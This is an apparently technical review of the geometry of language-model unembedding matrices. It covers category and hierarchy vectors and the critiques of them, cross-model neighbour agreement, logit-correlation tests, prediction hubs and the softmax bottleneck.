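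Whitening the matrix first reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 per cent. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the fall to whitening removing overlaps that are also present in people's judgements. Whitening also amplifies noise in low-variance directions, which could contribute to the fall, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the result supports using the centred cosine rather than the whitened one for questions about human associations.

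Five of the nine models in the study (the three Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) tie their embeddings, so the main results describe unembedding vectors. In the other four, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, the vectors come from a separate input matrix.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found a similar pattern in the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models. With 32 directions, the correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8 in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. So the structure also appears outside tied matrices, though the hidden states came from prompts containing a question about each word.

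### Categories and hierarchies in unembedding vectors

Opposites give a direction for a contrast, but a category such as "animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the causal inner product to such categories. They argue that adding a vector for "animal" to the final hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between " dog" and " cat". That requires every animal word's row to have the same dot product with the vector, and a suitable choice of origin makes the dot product zero for all other words.

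The theory also predicts how a category's vector relates to that of a larger category containing it. Write a for the animal vector and m for the mammal vector, both after whitening, and scale a so that its dot product with every animal's row is ‖a‖². Mammals are animals, so the average row of the mammals also has this dot product with a. If m is that average, then

a · m = ‖a‖², and so a · (m − a) = 0

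The mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 WordNet categories. For each category, they used 70 per cent of its words to find a direction in which the words' rows had a large mean compared with their spread. They took the dot products of the remaining words' rows with this vector, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After Park and colleagues shuffled the rows, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

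The vectors of sibling categories, such as "mammal" and "bird", were similar too, and categories closer together in WordNet had more similar vectors. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not between a category and one that contains it, because those two still shared words.

Park and colleagues also took the difference between two category vectors, scaled it to length 1, and computed how adding it to the hidden state changes the logits.

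| Added contrast | Change in log-odds for that contrast | Contrast within a subcategory | Change in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs of words. The average changes within subcategories are near zero, as predicted, but a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often shift by a factor of three or more. Each change in log-odds equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two rows of the matrix, so the results don't depend on any text. They describe the geometry of the matrix and do not test how the network behaves.

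### Nonsense categories and the reply

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* replaced the animal categories in an early version of this work with five groups of about 100 random words each. It reports that these groups gave perpendicular vectors too, as did replacing Gemma's trained matrix with random numbers. The random groups also formed the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which Park and colleagues had presented as the shape of a set of categories.

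A small example shows why. Take six tokens, a to f, whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". The average blegg row is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with the lant row is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself, so

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The predicted right angle appears even though the categories are meaningless. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* adds the rows instead of averaging them, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 for this relation, but the point holds for averages. Rows in a real model are only approximately perpendicular after whitening, so the result is also approximate. Finding a simplex is even less informative, because almost any few points in 2,048 dimensions form one.

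The lengths of the category vectors can still distinguish real groups from random ones. The average of 100 perpendicular rows of length 1 has length 0.1, but if the rows have cosines of 0.1 with each other, their average has length 0.33. This fits an informal replication with tokens drawn from Gemma's vocabulary, in which random groups also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

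Park and colleagues added two baselines in response. The first replaces each category's true parent, the next larger category, with a random one, which moves the cosine far from zero. Park, the first author, cited this as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not explain the right angles. That is correct, because m − a contains −a, so the cosine between a and m − a is −0.71 when m and a are perpendicular and equally long. But the nonsense categories passed the test because each small group was part of a larger one, not because of high dimensionality.

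The second baseline addresses that problem. Park and colleagues shuffled the rows and estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so the sample for "mammal" was no longer a subset of the sample for "animal". The cosine moved from about 0 to about −0.2 with shuffled rows but stayed near 0 with the original rows.

The size of the shift agrees with a simple calculation. If the rows are perpendicular and the larger category has r times as many words as the smaller one, the expected cosine is roughly

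−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This is −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. The 0.3 in the numerator is the share of the smaller category's sampled words that are missing from the larger category's sample. The missing words have little effect in the original matrix because their rows resemble those of the other animals. The test therefore shows that category members share a component, which the held-out words already showed more directly.

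The critics also tested emotions. They expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the vectors appeared to be nearly perpendicular. When Park estimated a vector for each emotion, the cosine between them was 0.22. This would be expected if the rows for opposite words share a component for the contexts that fit both words. Separating joy from sadness requires the difference between the two vectors.

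### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Even a real hierarchy in the rows doesn't show that the network has a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry*, from May 2026, derives the same geometry from the assumption that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. In English Wikipedia, with a window of 16 words, the average of the statistic M falls approximately exponentially with the number of steps s between two nouns:

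M ≈ 1.967 exp(−1.235 s)

Each step between two nouns reduces M by about 71 per cent. Nouns one step apart are neighbours about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, and nouns two steps apart about 1.2 times.

The dot products of word2vec vectors approximate M, so the vectors' main directions follow from M's eigenvectors. In an example hierarchy, "organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" are at the bottom. If M depends only on distance in the hierarchy, swapping the plant and animal branches leaves M unchanged. One eigenvector can therefore give all plants one sign and all animals the other. Further eigenvectors separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry* proves that the broad splits come before the finer ones when M is positive and decreases with distance.

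To test this on Gemma 2B, the paper takes thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. For each tree, it compares the k main directions of the word vectors with those the formula predicts. The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and k/15 on average if they are unrelated. Gemma's unembedding vectors match the prediction much better than shuffled rows do.

They also beat a stricter control that shuffles the 15 vectors only within their own tree. This control keeps the same words and all the similarities between them, so a match above it means that the words' positions in the hierarchy matter, not just their shared topic (organisms, for example). The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than in Gemma's unembedding matrix.

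The formula also reproduces Park and colleagues' right angles. Vectors built only from the fitted curve, without a language model, gave cosines near zero for true parents and clearly different ones for random parents. So we can't conclude from these angles that Gemma's rows are arranged to allow clean interventions on categories. Co-occurrence is enough to explain the angles, although the theory covers word2vec and not the training of a transformer.

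After this exchange, there is still good evidence that members of a WordNet category share a component in Gemma's unembedding vectors, that sibling categories resemble each other, and that broad distinctions take up larger directions than fine ones. All three results depend on which row belongs to which word. On their own, right angles and simplices are not evidence of meaning, and the claim that they reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies has lost most of its support. None of these experiments shows that synonyms are closer to each other than opposites are.

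### How far models agree on neighbourhoods

If a neighbour reflects how people use words, it should also appear in other models trained on similar text. Lee and colleagues tested this within three families whose members share a tokenizer: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They computed the cosines between all pairs of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated the results between models. The correlations were mostly high in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low in Gemma 2.

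The larger Llama 3 models are untied, so their input and output matrices can be compared directly. Correlations with other models were high for the output matrices and low for the input matrices. This is evidence that neighbours in the output matrix are fairly stable across models, and another reason not to assume that findings about input embeddings apply to unembedding vectors.

Two models could have a high overall correlation but different nearest neighbours for many tokens, so Lee and colleagues also compared local neighbourhoods. They approximated each token's row as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. All other tokens get a weight of zero, so if a token's neighbours in one model are all different from those in the other, the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0. The cosine was high for most tokens in the Llama 3 output matrices.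 Some had a cosine of 0, and Lee and colleagues suspect these are under-trained.

The Llama models are not independent, however. Meta built the 11-billion-parameter vision model on the 8-billion-parameter text model and trained the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models partly on the outputs of larger ones. The GPT-2 models are a fairer test, but they too share a tokenizer and training data. Agreement between models from different developers would be stronger evidence. To measure it, one can compare the neighbour lists of tokens that appear in both vocabularies.

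If a token has the same neighbour in models trained from different random starting values, that neighbour is unlikely to be an accident of those values. The agreement doesn't show how the two tokens are related, though, because spelling variants recur across models just as synonyms do. Researchers comparing neighbour lists should therefore report agreement separately for each relation, such as synonymy or spelling variation, and use random tokens of similar frequency as the baseline.

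## Checking neighbours against the model's predictions

The centred cosine between two rows would equal the correlation between their logits if final hidden states varied equally in every direction, but real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The closeness of two rows therefore only suggests that the model's predictions for their tokens are related. Testing this requires running the model on text.

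One can correlate two tokens' logits, check which contexts a logit separates, or add a token's unembedding row to the hidden state. None of the studies discussed so far has run these tests on pairs of synonyms or inflections. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They steered Gemma 3 4B towards third-person verb forms, using a probe for the grammatical form instead of a single token's row.

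### Correlating two tokens' logits

With w*_i for the centred row of token i and m for the average final hidden state, as before, the token's centred logit w*_i · h averages w*_i · m over a text. In any one context, the logit therefore differs from its average by w*_i · (h − m). Multiplying the deviations of two tokens and averaging over all contexts gives their covariance:

cov(z*_i, z*_j) = w*_iᵀ S w*_j, where S = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

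The matrix S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two logits gives their correlation:

r_ij = w*_iᵀ S w*_j / √(w*_iᵀ S w*_i × w*_jᵀ S w*_j)

Neither ambiguity of the softmax classifier affects this measure. Centring removes any shift shared by all the rows. Multiplying the rows by an invertible matrix A changes S to (Aᵀ)⁻¹ S A⁻¹, so A cancels in the product w*_iᵀ S w*_j.

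Suppose the hidden states have variances of 4 and 0.04 along two uncorrelated axes. The centred rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their logits have a covariance of 4 − 0.04 = 3.96 and variances of 4.04. The correlation is 3.96/4.04, or about 0.98. The opposite can happen too:

| Centred rows | Cosine | Logit correlation | Standard deviation of each logit | Standard deviation of the log-odds |
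|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 | 2.01 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.4 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the log-odds, z_i − z_j, which doesn't depend on the choice of centre. A value of 0.4 means that the odds between the two tokens typically vary by a factor of about 1.5. The odds are equally stable for both pairs, but only the first pair's logits rise and fall together. A high correlation is evidence that the same contexts favour both tokens. A small standard deviation is evidence that either the two tokens are nearly interchangeable or neither logit varies much.

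With centred rows in W and one final hidden state per line of H, a few lines of code give the correlation of token i with every other token:

```python
H = H - H.mean(dim=0)
S = H.T @ H / len(H)
cov = W @ (S @ W[i])
var = ((W @ S) * W).sum(dim=1)
r = cov / (var * var[i]).sqrt()
```

If the rows are folded, H must contain x̂ instead of h. Neighbouring positions in a text have related hidden states, so it is safest to take one position per document. With 10,000 independent contexts, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.01, but the highest of 200,000 chance correlations would still be about 0.05.

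The choice of contexts matters more than their number. At most positions in a text, " happy" and " glad" are both very improbable, and training hardly constrains such low probabilities. Yet a fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ affects the correlation as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.001. One remedy is to use only positions where an adjective came next. Selecting positions where at least one of the two tokens is probable would bias the result, because a low logit for one token would then imply a high logit for the other.

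### Separating the contexts of two tokens

A correlation says nothing about which word actually followed. The separation test uses that information. It sorts contexts into those where " glad" came next, those where " happy" did, and those where some other adjective of similar frequency did. It then makes two comparisons:

- Is the centred logit of " glad" higher before " happy" than before the other adjectives? If so, the row for " glad" responds to something that the contexts of the two words share.
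- Are the log-odds of " glad" against " happy" higher before " glad" than before " happy"? If so, the rows also distinguish the two words.

A suitable score is the share of pairs, one context from each group, in which the context expected to have the higher value does. This share is 0.5 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if every value in the expected group is higher than every value in the other. A frequency offset doesn't affect the share, because it adds the same constant to a token's logit in every context. With 100 contexts in each group, the standard error of a share near 0.5 is about 0.04.

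For example, suppose the centred logit of " glad" averages 8 before " happy" and 2 before other adjectives, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The score is 0.98. If the log-odds of " glad" against " happy" average 0.5 before " glad" and −0.5 before " happy", with the same standard deviation, the score is only 0.64. The row for " glad" would then distinguish the contexts of both words from those of other adjectives, but hardly from each other.

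For other relations, the argument from training suggests that the log-odds should separate " run" from "Run" almost perfectly, and " run" from " runs" nearly as well. It also suggests that the score for opposites should rise with the length of the preceding text. Comparing against random contexts would be too easy a test for any of these pairs, since grammar alone separates most adjectives from most other words. The test text should also be newer than the model's training data, because a model can predict the exact word in a passage it has memorised.

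Earlier work on image classification also judges classes by how easily a classifier confuses them. *ClassSim* (2018) defines the similarity of two classes as the overlap between their distributions, which it estimates from a trained classifier's outputs. *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors* (2020) plots the number of misclassifications against the cosine between class vectors. This is the closest counterpart to checking neighbouring rows against predictions.

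### Adding a row to the hidden state

If the neighbours of " run" share its uses, pushing the hidden state towards " run" might be expected to make them more probable too. Adding α times row i to the final hidden state changes each token's logit and probability as follows:

z_k → z_k + α w_i · w_k

p_k → p_k exp(α w_i · w_k) / (sum over all tokens)

In the toy model with h = (2, 1), adding the row for " run" to h raises the logits of " run" by 1.04 and " runs" by 1.00, and lowers the logit of " table" by 0.44. The probability of " run" rises from 0.46 to 0.48, " runs" stays at 0.51, and " table" falls from 0.03 to 0.01.

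For any text, ranking tokens by their change in logit gives the same order as ranking them by the dot product w_i · w_k. The addition test only recomputes these dot products, so it can't confirm a neighbour list based on them. The text does determine which probabilities change visibly. For a small α, token k becomes more probable only if w_i · w_k exceeds the average dot product across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A neighbour with a probability of 10⁻⁸ remains negligible even if that doubles.

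The order also depends on the coordinates. The stretched toy model makes the same predictions as the original, but the first coordinate of each row is one tenth as large. Its row for " run" is (0.1, 0.2), and adding this row to the hidden state raises the score of " runs" by 0.109, " table" by 0.055 and " run" by 0.050. Park and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a type mismatch, because a probe, like an unembedding row, is a function that assigns a score to hidden states. Adding it to a hidden state only makes sense if the space of these functions and the space of hidden states have the same geometry.

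Multiplying the centred row by S removes this dependence. The vector S w*_i changes with the coordinates as a hidden state does. According to a linear regression, it points in the direction the hidden state moves, on average, when the logit for token i is higher. Adding α S w*_i to the hidden state changes the centred logit of token k by α w*_kᵀ S w*_i, which is α times the covariance of the centred logits of tokens i and k. For positive α, ranking tokens by how much their centred logits rise is therefore the same as ranking them by their logit covariance with token i.

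Park and colleagues propose another remedy, called dual steering. It starts from the average row that the model predicts:

φ(h) = Σ_k p_k w_k

Dual steering replaces the hidden state h with one whose average unembedding row, weighted by the predicted token probabilities, is φ(h) + t β. Here φ(h) is the average row at h, β is the probe, and t sets the strength. Among all hidden states with a given probe score, this one provably changes the original predictions least in KL divergence. For small t, dual steering amounts to adding t C⁻¹ β to h, where C is the covariance of the rows weighted by their current probabilities. The causal inner product uses the same formula with every token weighted equally.

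The example text is "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe for third-person verbs directly to the hidden state gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" before the intended forms became dominant. Dual steering moved the probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". This example covers only one context and one inflection, but it shows that a failed addition test is weak evidence against a link between two tokens, because the test may have added the wrong direction. Replacing β with a token's unembedding row would turn this method into a test of that token's neighbours.

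### Which tokens share a boundary

Another way to ask whether two tokens compete is to look at the regions where each has the highest logit. Ma and Wolfinger describe these regions as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. In a model without output biases, token i's region has the centre w_i/2 and the weight ‖w_i‖²/4, and a hidden state belongs to the token for which

‖h − w_i/2‖² − ‖w_i‖²/4

is smallest. Expanding the square leaves ‖h‖² − w_i · h, so this token is the one with the highest logit. If all rows have the same length, the winner is simply the token whose row is nearest to h. Multiplying h by a positive number never changes the winner, so each region is a cone that starts at the origin.

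Two tokens share a boundary if some hidden state gives them equal logits above all others. Linear programming can check for such a state, but in a space with thousands of dimensions the answer is rarely informative. As given earlier, a third token k wins between two rows i and j of equal length only when c_ik + c_jk > 1 + c_ij. If all cosines between different rows lie between −0.1 and 0.4, the left side is at most 0.8 and the right side at least 0.9, so every pair of tokens shares a boundary, including " run" and " carbon". If lengths differ, some pairs may not share a boundary, and some tokens may have no region at all.

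The useful question is which boundaries the model's hidden states come near. To answer it, one can record the two most probable tokens at each position in a text. With n_ij for the number of positions where tokens i and j are the top two, n_i and n_j for the number where each is one of the top two, and N for the number of positions, a rough measure of how much they compete is

n_ij N / (n_i n_j)

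A high value means the two tokens compete more often than we would expect from their separate counts. This measure needs many occurrences, so it suits common words best.

A straight line between two hidden states can also miss the boundary between their predicted tokens. Halfway along the line, each token's logit is the average of its logits at the two ends, so its probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities there. Park and colleagues did this with one context that predicted "Paris" and one that predicted "Berlin". Near the midpoint, both cities became less probable, while "the" and "called", which fitted both contexts, became more probable.

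Ma and Wolfinger also use the regions to look for hierarchies. Their domination score from token j to token k equals the logit of j minus the logit of k at the hidden state w_k/2. Without biases, this is

(w_j · w_k − ‖w_k‖²) / 2

A positive score means that moving the hidden state h from zero along k's row raises j's logit above k's. Ma and Wolfinger interpret this as j's region containing k's, but the regions do not overlap. In one dimension, if j's row is 2 and k's is 1, the score is 0.5, yet j has the higher logit for every positive h and k for every negative h.

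The score may still be useful as a measure of relatedness. For "Dogs" in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it separates more specific words ("puppy" and "barking") from more general ones ("Pets" and "Animals"), which distance alone does not do. Ma and Wolfinger tested whether words in four WordNet categories score higher with their category word than random tokens do. In Phi-2, between 59 and 88 per cent did. In Pythia-70M, the figures were 92 per cent for animals and 90 for plants, but only 56 for events and 45 for cognition, against a random baseline of about 54.

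Row length could account for part of these results. The formula subtracts ‖w_k‖², so a word with a short row scores higher with any category word, related or not. Phi-2's output biases have a similar effect. Scoring "dog" with "plant" as well as with "animal" would show how much of the result depends on the category.

### Frequent tokens that are close to many contexts

Some tokens are among a model's top predictions in many different contexts. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, ran five models on 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections and recorded the ten most probable next tokens for each context. They call a token a prediction hub if it appears in at least 100 of these lists. Typical hubs are "the", "and", "in", the comma and the line break.

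They also looked for hubs among the rows themselves by listing each row's ten nearest rows. The table gives their results for prediction on a sample of the Pile and for neighbour lists that rank rows in the same order as raw cosine does.

| Model | Prediction hubs | Lists with the top prediction hub | Row hubs | Lists with the top row hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 540 | 11,715 | 213 | 480 |
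| OLMo 7B | 519 | 11,795 | 2 | 153 |
| OPT 6.7B | 536 | 12,335 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Mistral 7B | 527 | 12,376 | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama 3 8B | 501 | 15,174 | 157 | 9,633 |

Prediction hubs tend to be tokens that are frequent in the text being processed. In Pythia, the number of lists containing a hub had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the hub's frequency in the same text collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of novels. Pythia's most probable token was correct 39 per cent of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28 per cent when it was not. Hubs existed early in training, but their link with frequency strengthened as training continued.

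Two tokens can appear together in thousands of top-ten lists just because both are common. The logit correlation avoids part of this problem by subtracting each token's average logit. It still depends on the type of text, so a reported correlation should come with the name of the text collection used.

The row hubs are mostly junk. In Pythia they include "neighb", "disappe" and line breaks followed by dozens of spaces, and in OPT the markers for padding and masked text. Their frequency has no clear relation to how many lists they appear in. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing rows should correct for hubs. One of the methods they list, cross-domain similarity local scaling, ranks neighbours by

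2 cos(w_i, w_j) − a_i − a_j

where a_i is the average cosine between row i and its own nearest neighbours. A hub has a high average, so it drops down the list. Centring the rows and removing under-trained tokens may already eliminate many hubs. For those that remain, the separation test often cannot help, because there may be no contexts in which such a token came next.

### Similar predictions without similar neighbours

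A neighbour that passes these tests in one model might not be a neighbour in another model that predicts text equally well. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues constructed an extreme case by taking a model whose rows all have the same length and swapping the rows between tokens. They then moved each hidden state to keep its angle with the row of its most probable token the same. As the rows get longer, both models give that token a probability close to 1, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. Tokens that were neighbours in one model can still be far apart in the other.

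The construction works because each context has one nearly certain continuation, so the order of the remaining tokens hardly matters. Image classification is often similar. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, Nielsen and colleagues found that similarly accurate models had quite different internal vectors. Ordinary text allows many continuations. If " happy" and " glad" each have a probability of 0.3 in some context, a second model must give both a high logit there to match the first model's predictions. This should constrain the rows of common words much more than those of rare tokens.

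In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proved that if two models' centred logits differ little on average, an approximately linear map relates their hidden states. Close probabilities do not guarantee this. The guarantee depends on the covariance matrix of the logits, whose entries the correlation test uses for single pairs of tokens. It weakens when the logits vary very little along one of the model's d dimensions, because a small difference in logits can then correspond to a large difference in the hidden states.

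They also trained small models to imitate larger ones on synthetic data and images. Models trained to match the logits kept more of the original's linear structure than models trained to match the probabilities by minimising KL divergence. Neither study tested language models, so we don't know whether the same holds for the neighbours of words. Lee and colleagues found high agreement between the output matrices of the Llama 3 models, which suggests that training can produce more similar neighbourhoods than the theory guarantees, although those models are not independent.

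A linear map can change cosines but not logit correlations, so the correlations are better for comparing a pair of tokens across models. Both models must process the same text and have the two tokens in their vocabularies. If the tokenizers differ, the comparison should use only positions where both place a token boundary.

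## What the softmax bottleneck forces tokens to share

The gpt-oss models compute 201,088 logits from a final hidden state of 2,880 numbers, so they cannot set every token's logit independently. Researchers call the resulting limit on a model's predictions the softmax bottleneck. Some unrelated tokens may have similar rows only because the space is too small to keep all tokens apart. Whether this explains such puzzling neighbours depends on how much overlap the limit forces.

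### Deriving the limit

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, derived the limit for recurrent networks, but it holds for any network that ends in an unembedding matrix and a softmax. Take a table of log-probabilities with one row per token and one column per context. The entry for token i in context c is

log p_i(c) = w_i · h_c − log Σ_j exp(w_j · h_c)

The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. The dot products w_i · h_c form a table of rank at most d, because every column is a weighted sum of the d columns of the unembedding matrix. The second term is the same for every token in a context, so subtracting it raises the rank by at most one. The whole table therefore has rank at most d + 1, however powerful the rest of the network is.

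For gpt-oss this maximum is 2,881, while a table of arbitrary distributions over its vocabulary could have rank 201,088. If the true table for a language has rank above d + 1, the model must give a wrong distribution in at least one context.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this limit with a toy model that has one dimension and three tokens. The rows for tokens A, B and C are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29.

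| Hidden state | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2.55 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The log-odds of B against A are 0.16h and those of A against C are 0.26h, so both depend on the single number h. Whenever B is twice as probable as A, A is about three times as probable as C, and training the earlier layers cannot change that. If B and C are equally probable, A must be equally probable too, because its row lies between theirs. The model therefore cannot represent a context that allows B and C but excludes A.

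The derivation assumes that the logits go straight into the softmax. Soft-capping the logits, as Gemma 2 does, can raise the rank above d + 1, but it preserves their order, so it doesn't change which token rankings are possible.

### How much overlap the limit forces

The limit makes the rows depend on each other as a group. In gpt-oss, the logits of 2,880 tokens with linearly independent rows determine the logits of the other 198,208. That sounds severe, but the overlap it requires between any two tokens is small. Suppose all V rows have length 1. The squared cosines between all pairs, counting each token with itself, add up to at least V²/d. Removing the V pairs of a token with itself and averaging over the rest gives

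average squared cosine ≥ (V/d − 1) / (V − 1)

For gpt-oss, the square root of this minimum is about 0.0185. Random directions in 2,880 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.0186, so random rows are almost at the minimum. Hamilton and Mimno found a cosine of about 0.37 between tokens that differ only in a leading space, which is about 20 times larger. The limited number of dimensions can explain small overlaps between rows, but it does not require any close neighbours.

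Training places tokens with shared contexts near each other, and would do so even if the model had as many dimensions as tokens. The limit on dimensions adds pressure to drop minor distinctions between tokens. As Finlayson and colleagues explain, the best approximation of rank d + 1 to the true table, measured by squared error, keeps the table's d + 1 strongest patterns and loses the rest. A pattern is strong if it affects many tokens in many contexts, as the difference between singular and plural verbs does. A distinction between two rare surnames affects little of the table, so it is among the first to be lost. Language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the larger shared components reflect how tokens are used and that the arbitrary parts are mostly in the small remainders, especially those of rare tokens.

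### Which distributions are out of reach

Nobody knows the rank of the true table. Yang and colleagues thought it was high because the next word depends on the context in many ways. For example, "North" often precedes "Korea" in a report on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. They argued that if the rank were only a few hundred, a few hundred basic meanings would have to generate all the others, and that linguists know of no such set.

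They computed several softmax distributions from different hidden states and averaged the probabilities, which removes the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, this lowered the perplexity of the best comparable recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The gain fits their hypothesis but does not prove that rank was the obstacle, because averaging distributions also changes how the model learns.

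*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the hypothesis on real text. For a string in the Pile, the empirical distribution is the share of the string's occurrences that are followed by each token. Izzo compared these distributions with the predictions of Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a sample of roughly 84,000 strings of varied lengths and frequencies. The comparison used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the sample, but close to 1 for many other strings.

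To test how much of this gap the bottleneck could explain, Izzo replaced the network's output for each string with a vector of 2,560 freely adjustable numbers, matching the width of Pythia-2.8B. He trained these vectors together with a new unembedding matrix to reproduce the empirical distributions. They fit far more closely than even the largest fully trained model did. For these strings, 2,560 dimensions were enough, and most of Pythia's error had some other cause.

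Izzo concludes that the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues fails on this sample, but the two results are compatible. A table with a high exact rank can still be approximated well by one of low rank. Errors in tiny probabilities also barely affect total variation distance, although they matter as much as any others in a table of logarithms.

The sample is also easier to fit than it looks. Half of its empirical distributions have an entropy of at most 0.24 nats, about that of a distribution in which one token has a probability of 94 per cent and another has the rest. Fitting such distributions requires little rank. Izzo cautions that Pythia had to make about 300 billion predictions in training with one matrix, while the fit had to cover only 84,000 strings, although those strings occur about 254 billion times in the text.

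Strings with many plausible continuations would be a harder test. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's error rose with the entropy of the empirical distribution (rank correlation 0.81). Measuring the free fit only on strings with many plausible continuations would show whether the bottleneck contributes to the error on them.

Finlayson and colleagues found signs that it does in GPT-2. If a model minimises cross-entropy, the gradient for the hidden state is zero, so the true distribution p* and the predicted one p give the same average row:

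Σ_i p*_i w_i = Σ_i p_i w_i

Many distributions satisfy this equation. In the toy model at h = 2.55, probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 for tokens A, B and C give nearly the same average as the predicted 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Token A may therefore have received 33 per cent only because its row is close to a weighted average of the rows for B and C. If we also assume that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the predicted one, B and C must both be possible.

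They turned this into a sampling method that rejects tokens like A even when they are more probable than accepted ones. When they restricted sampling to few candidates, the method raised a score for resemblance to human text by 1.8 to 2.8 points in the four GPT-2 sizes. With looser settings no method was consistently best, and human raters preferred the new method only narrowly. The score rose as they used more of the unembedding matrix's structure, which is direct evidence that the bottleneck causes some of GPT-2's errors.

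Errors of this kind may matter little for the tokens a model ranks as most likely. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) report that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once. They also derive an upper bound on this number for any trained matrix. The distributions a model cannot represent are then mainly those that also specify exact probabilities for much less likely tokens.

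### Tokens that can never rank first

A different problem is that token A in the toy model never ranks first on its own, because B has the highest logit for every positive hidden state and C for every negative one. A's probability never exceeds 34 per cent. In general, a token can never be the model's top choice if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The row (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier four-token example lies inside the hull of the other three.

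A bias can allow such a token to come first. If A has a bias of 1 and the others have none, A comes first for hidden states between about −3.8 and 6.25. This region is bounded, so the size of the hidden state now matters as well as its direction.

In 2020, Demeter and colleagues used an approximate test to find tokens in small language models that can never score highest, according to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022). Grivas and colleagues built an exact test. It starts by using the unembedding row of the token being tested as the hidden state. If another token scores higher, it reflects the hidden state across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again. After 2,500 failed attempts, it uses linear programming, which either finds a hidden state that makes the token score highest or proves that none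 exists.

Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-2, and found that every token in them could rank first. Their search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could not rank first, and all 13 came from one group of models with 512 dimensions. Almost all of the 427 such tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were beginnings of real words. For an unembedding matrix with 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions.

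An informal analysis of GPT-2 reached a different result. The author searched for tokens that do not have the highest logit even when the hidden state equals their own unembedding row, and found mostly under-trained ones, such as " externalTo" and "quickShip". In the smallest model, the fragment " pione" had a higher logit than nearly all of them. The author then used linear programming to test whether any hidden state could give these tokens the highest logit. In GPT-2 XL, 4 of 33 readable candidates failed this test at first, and all 33 failed after the author added constants missing from the first version. The author later announced that another bug had affected the conclusions and that fewer tokens were impossible to produce than first reported.

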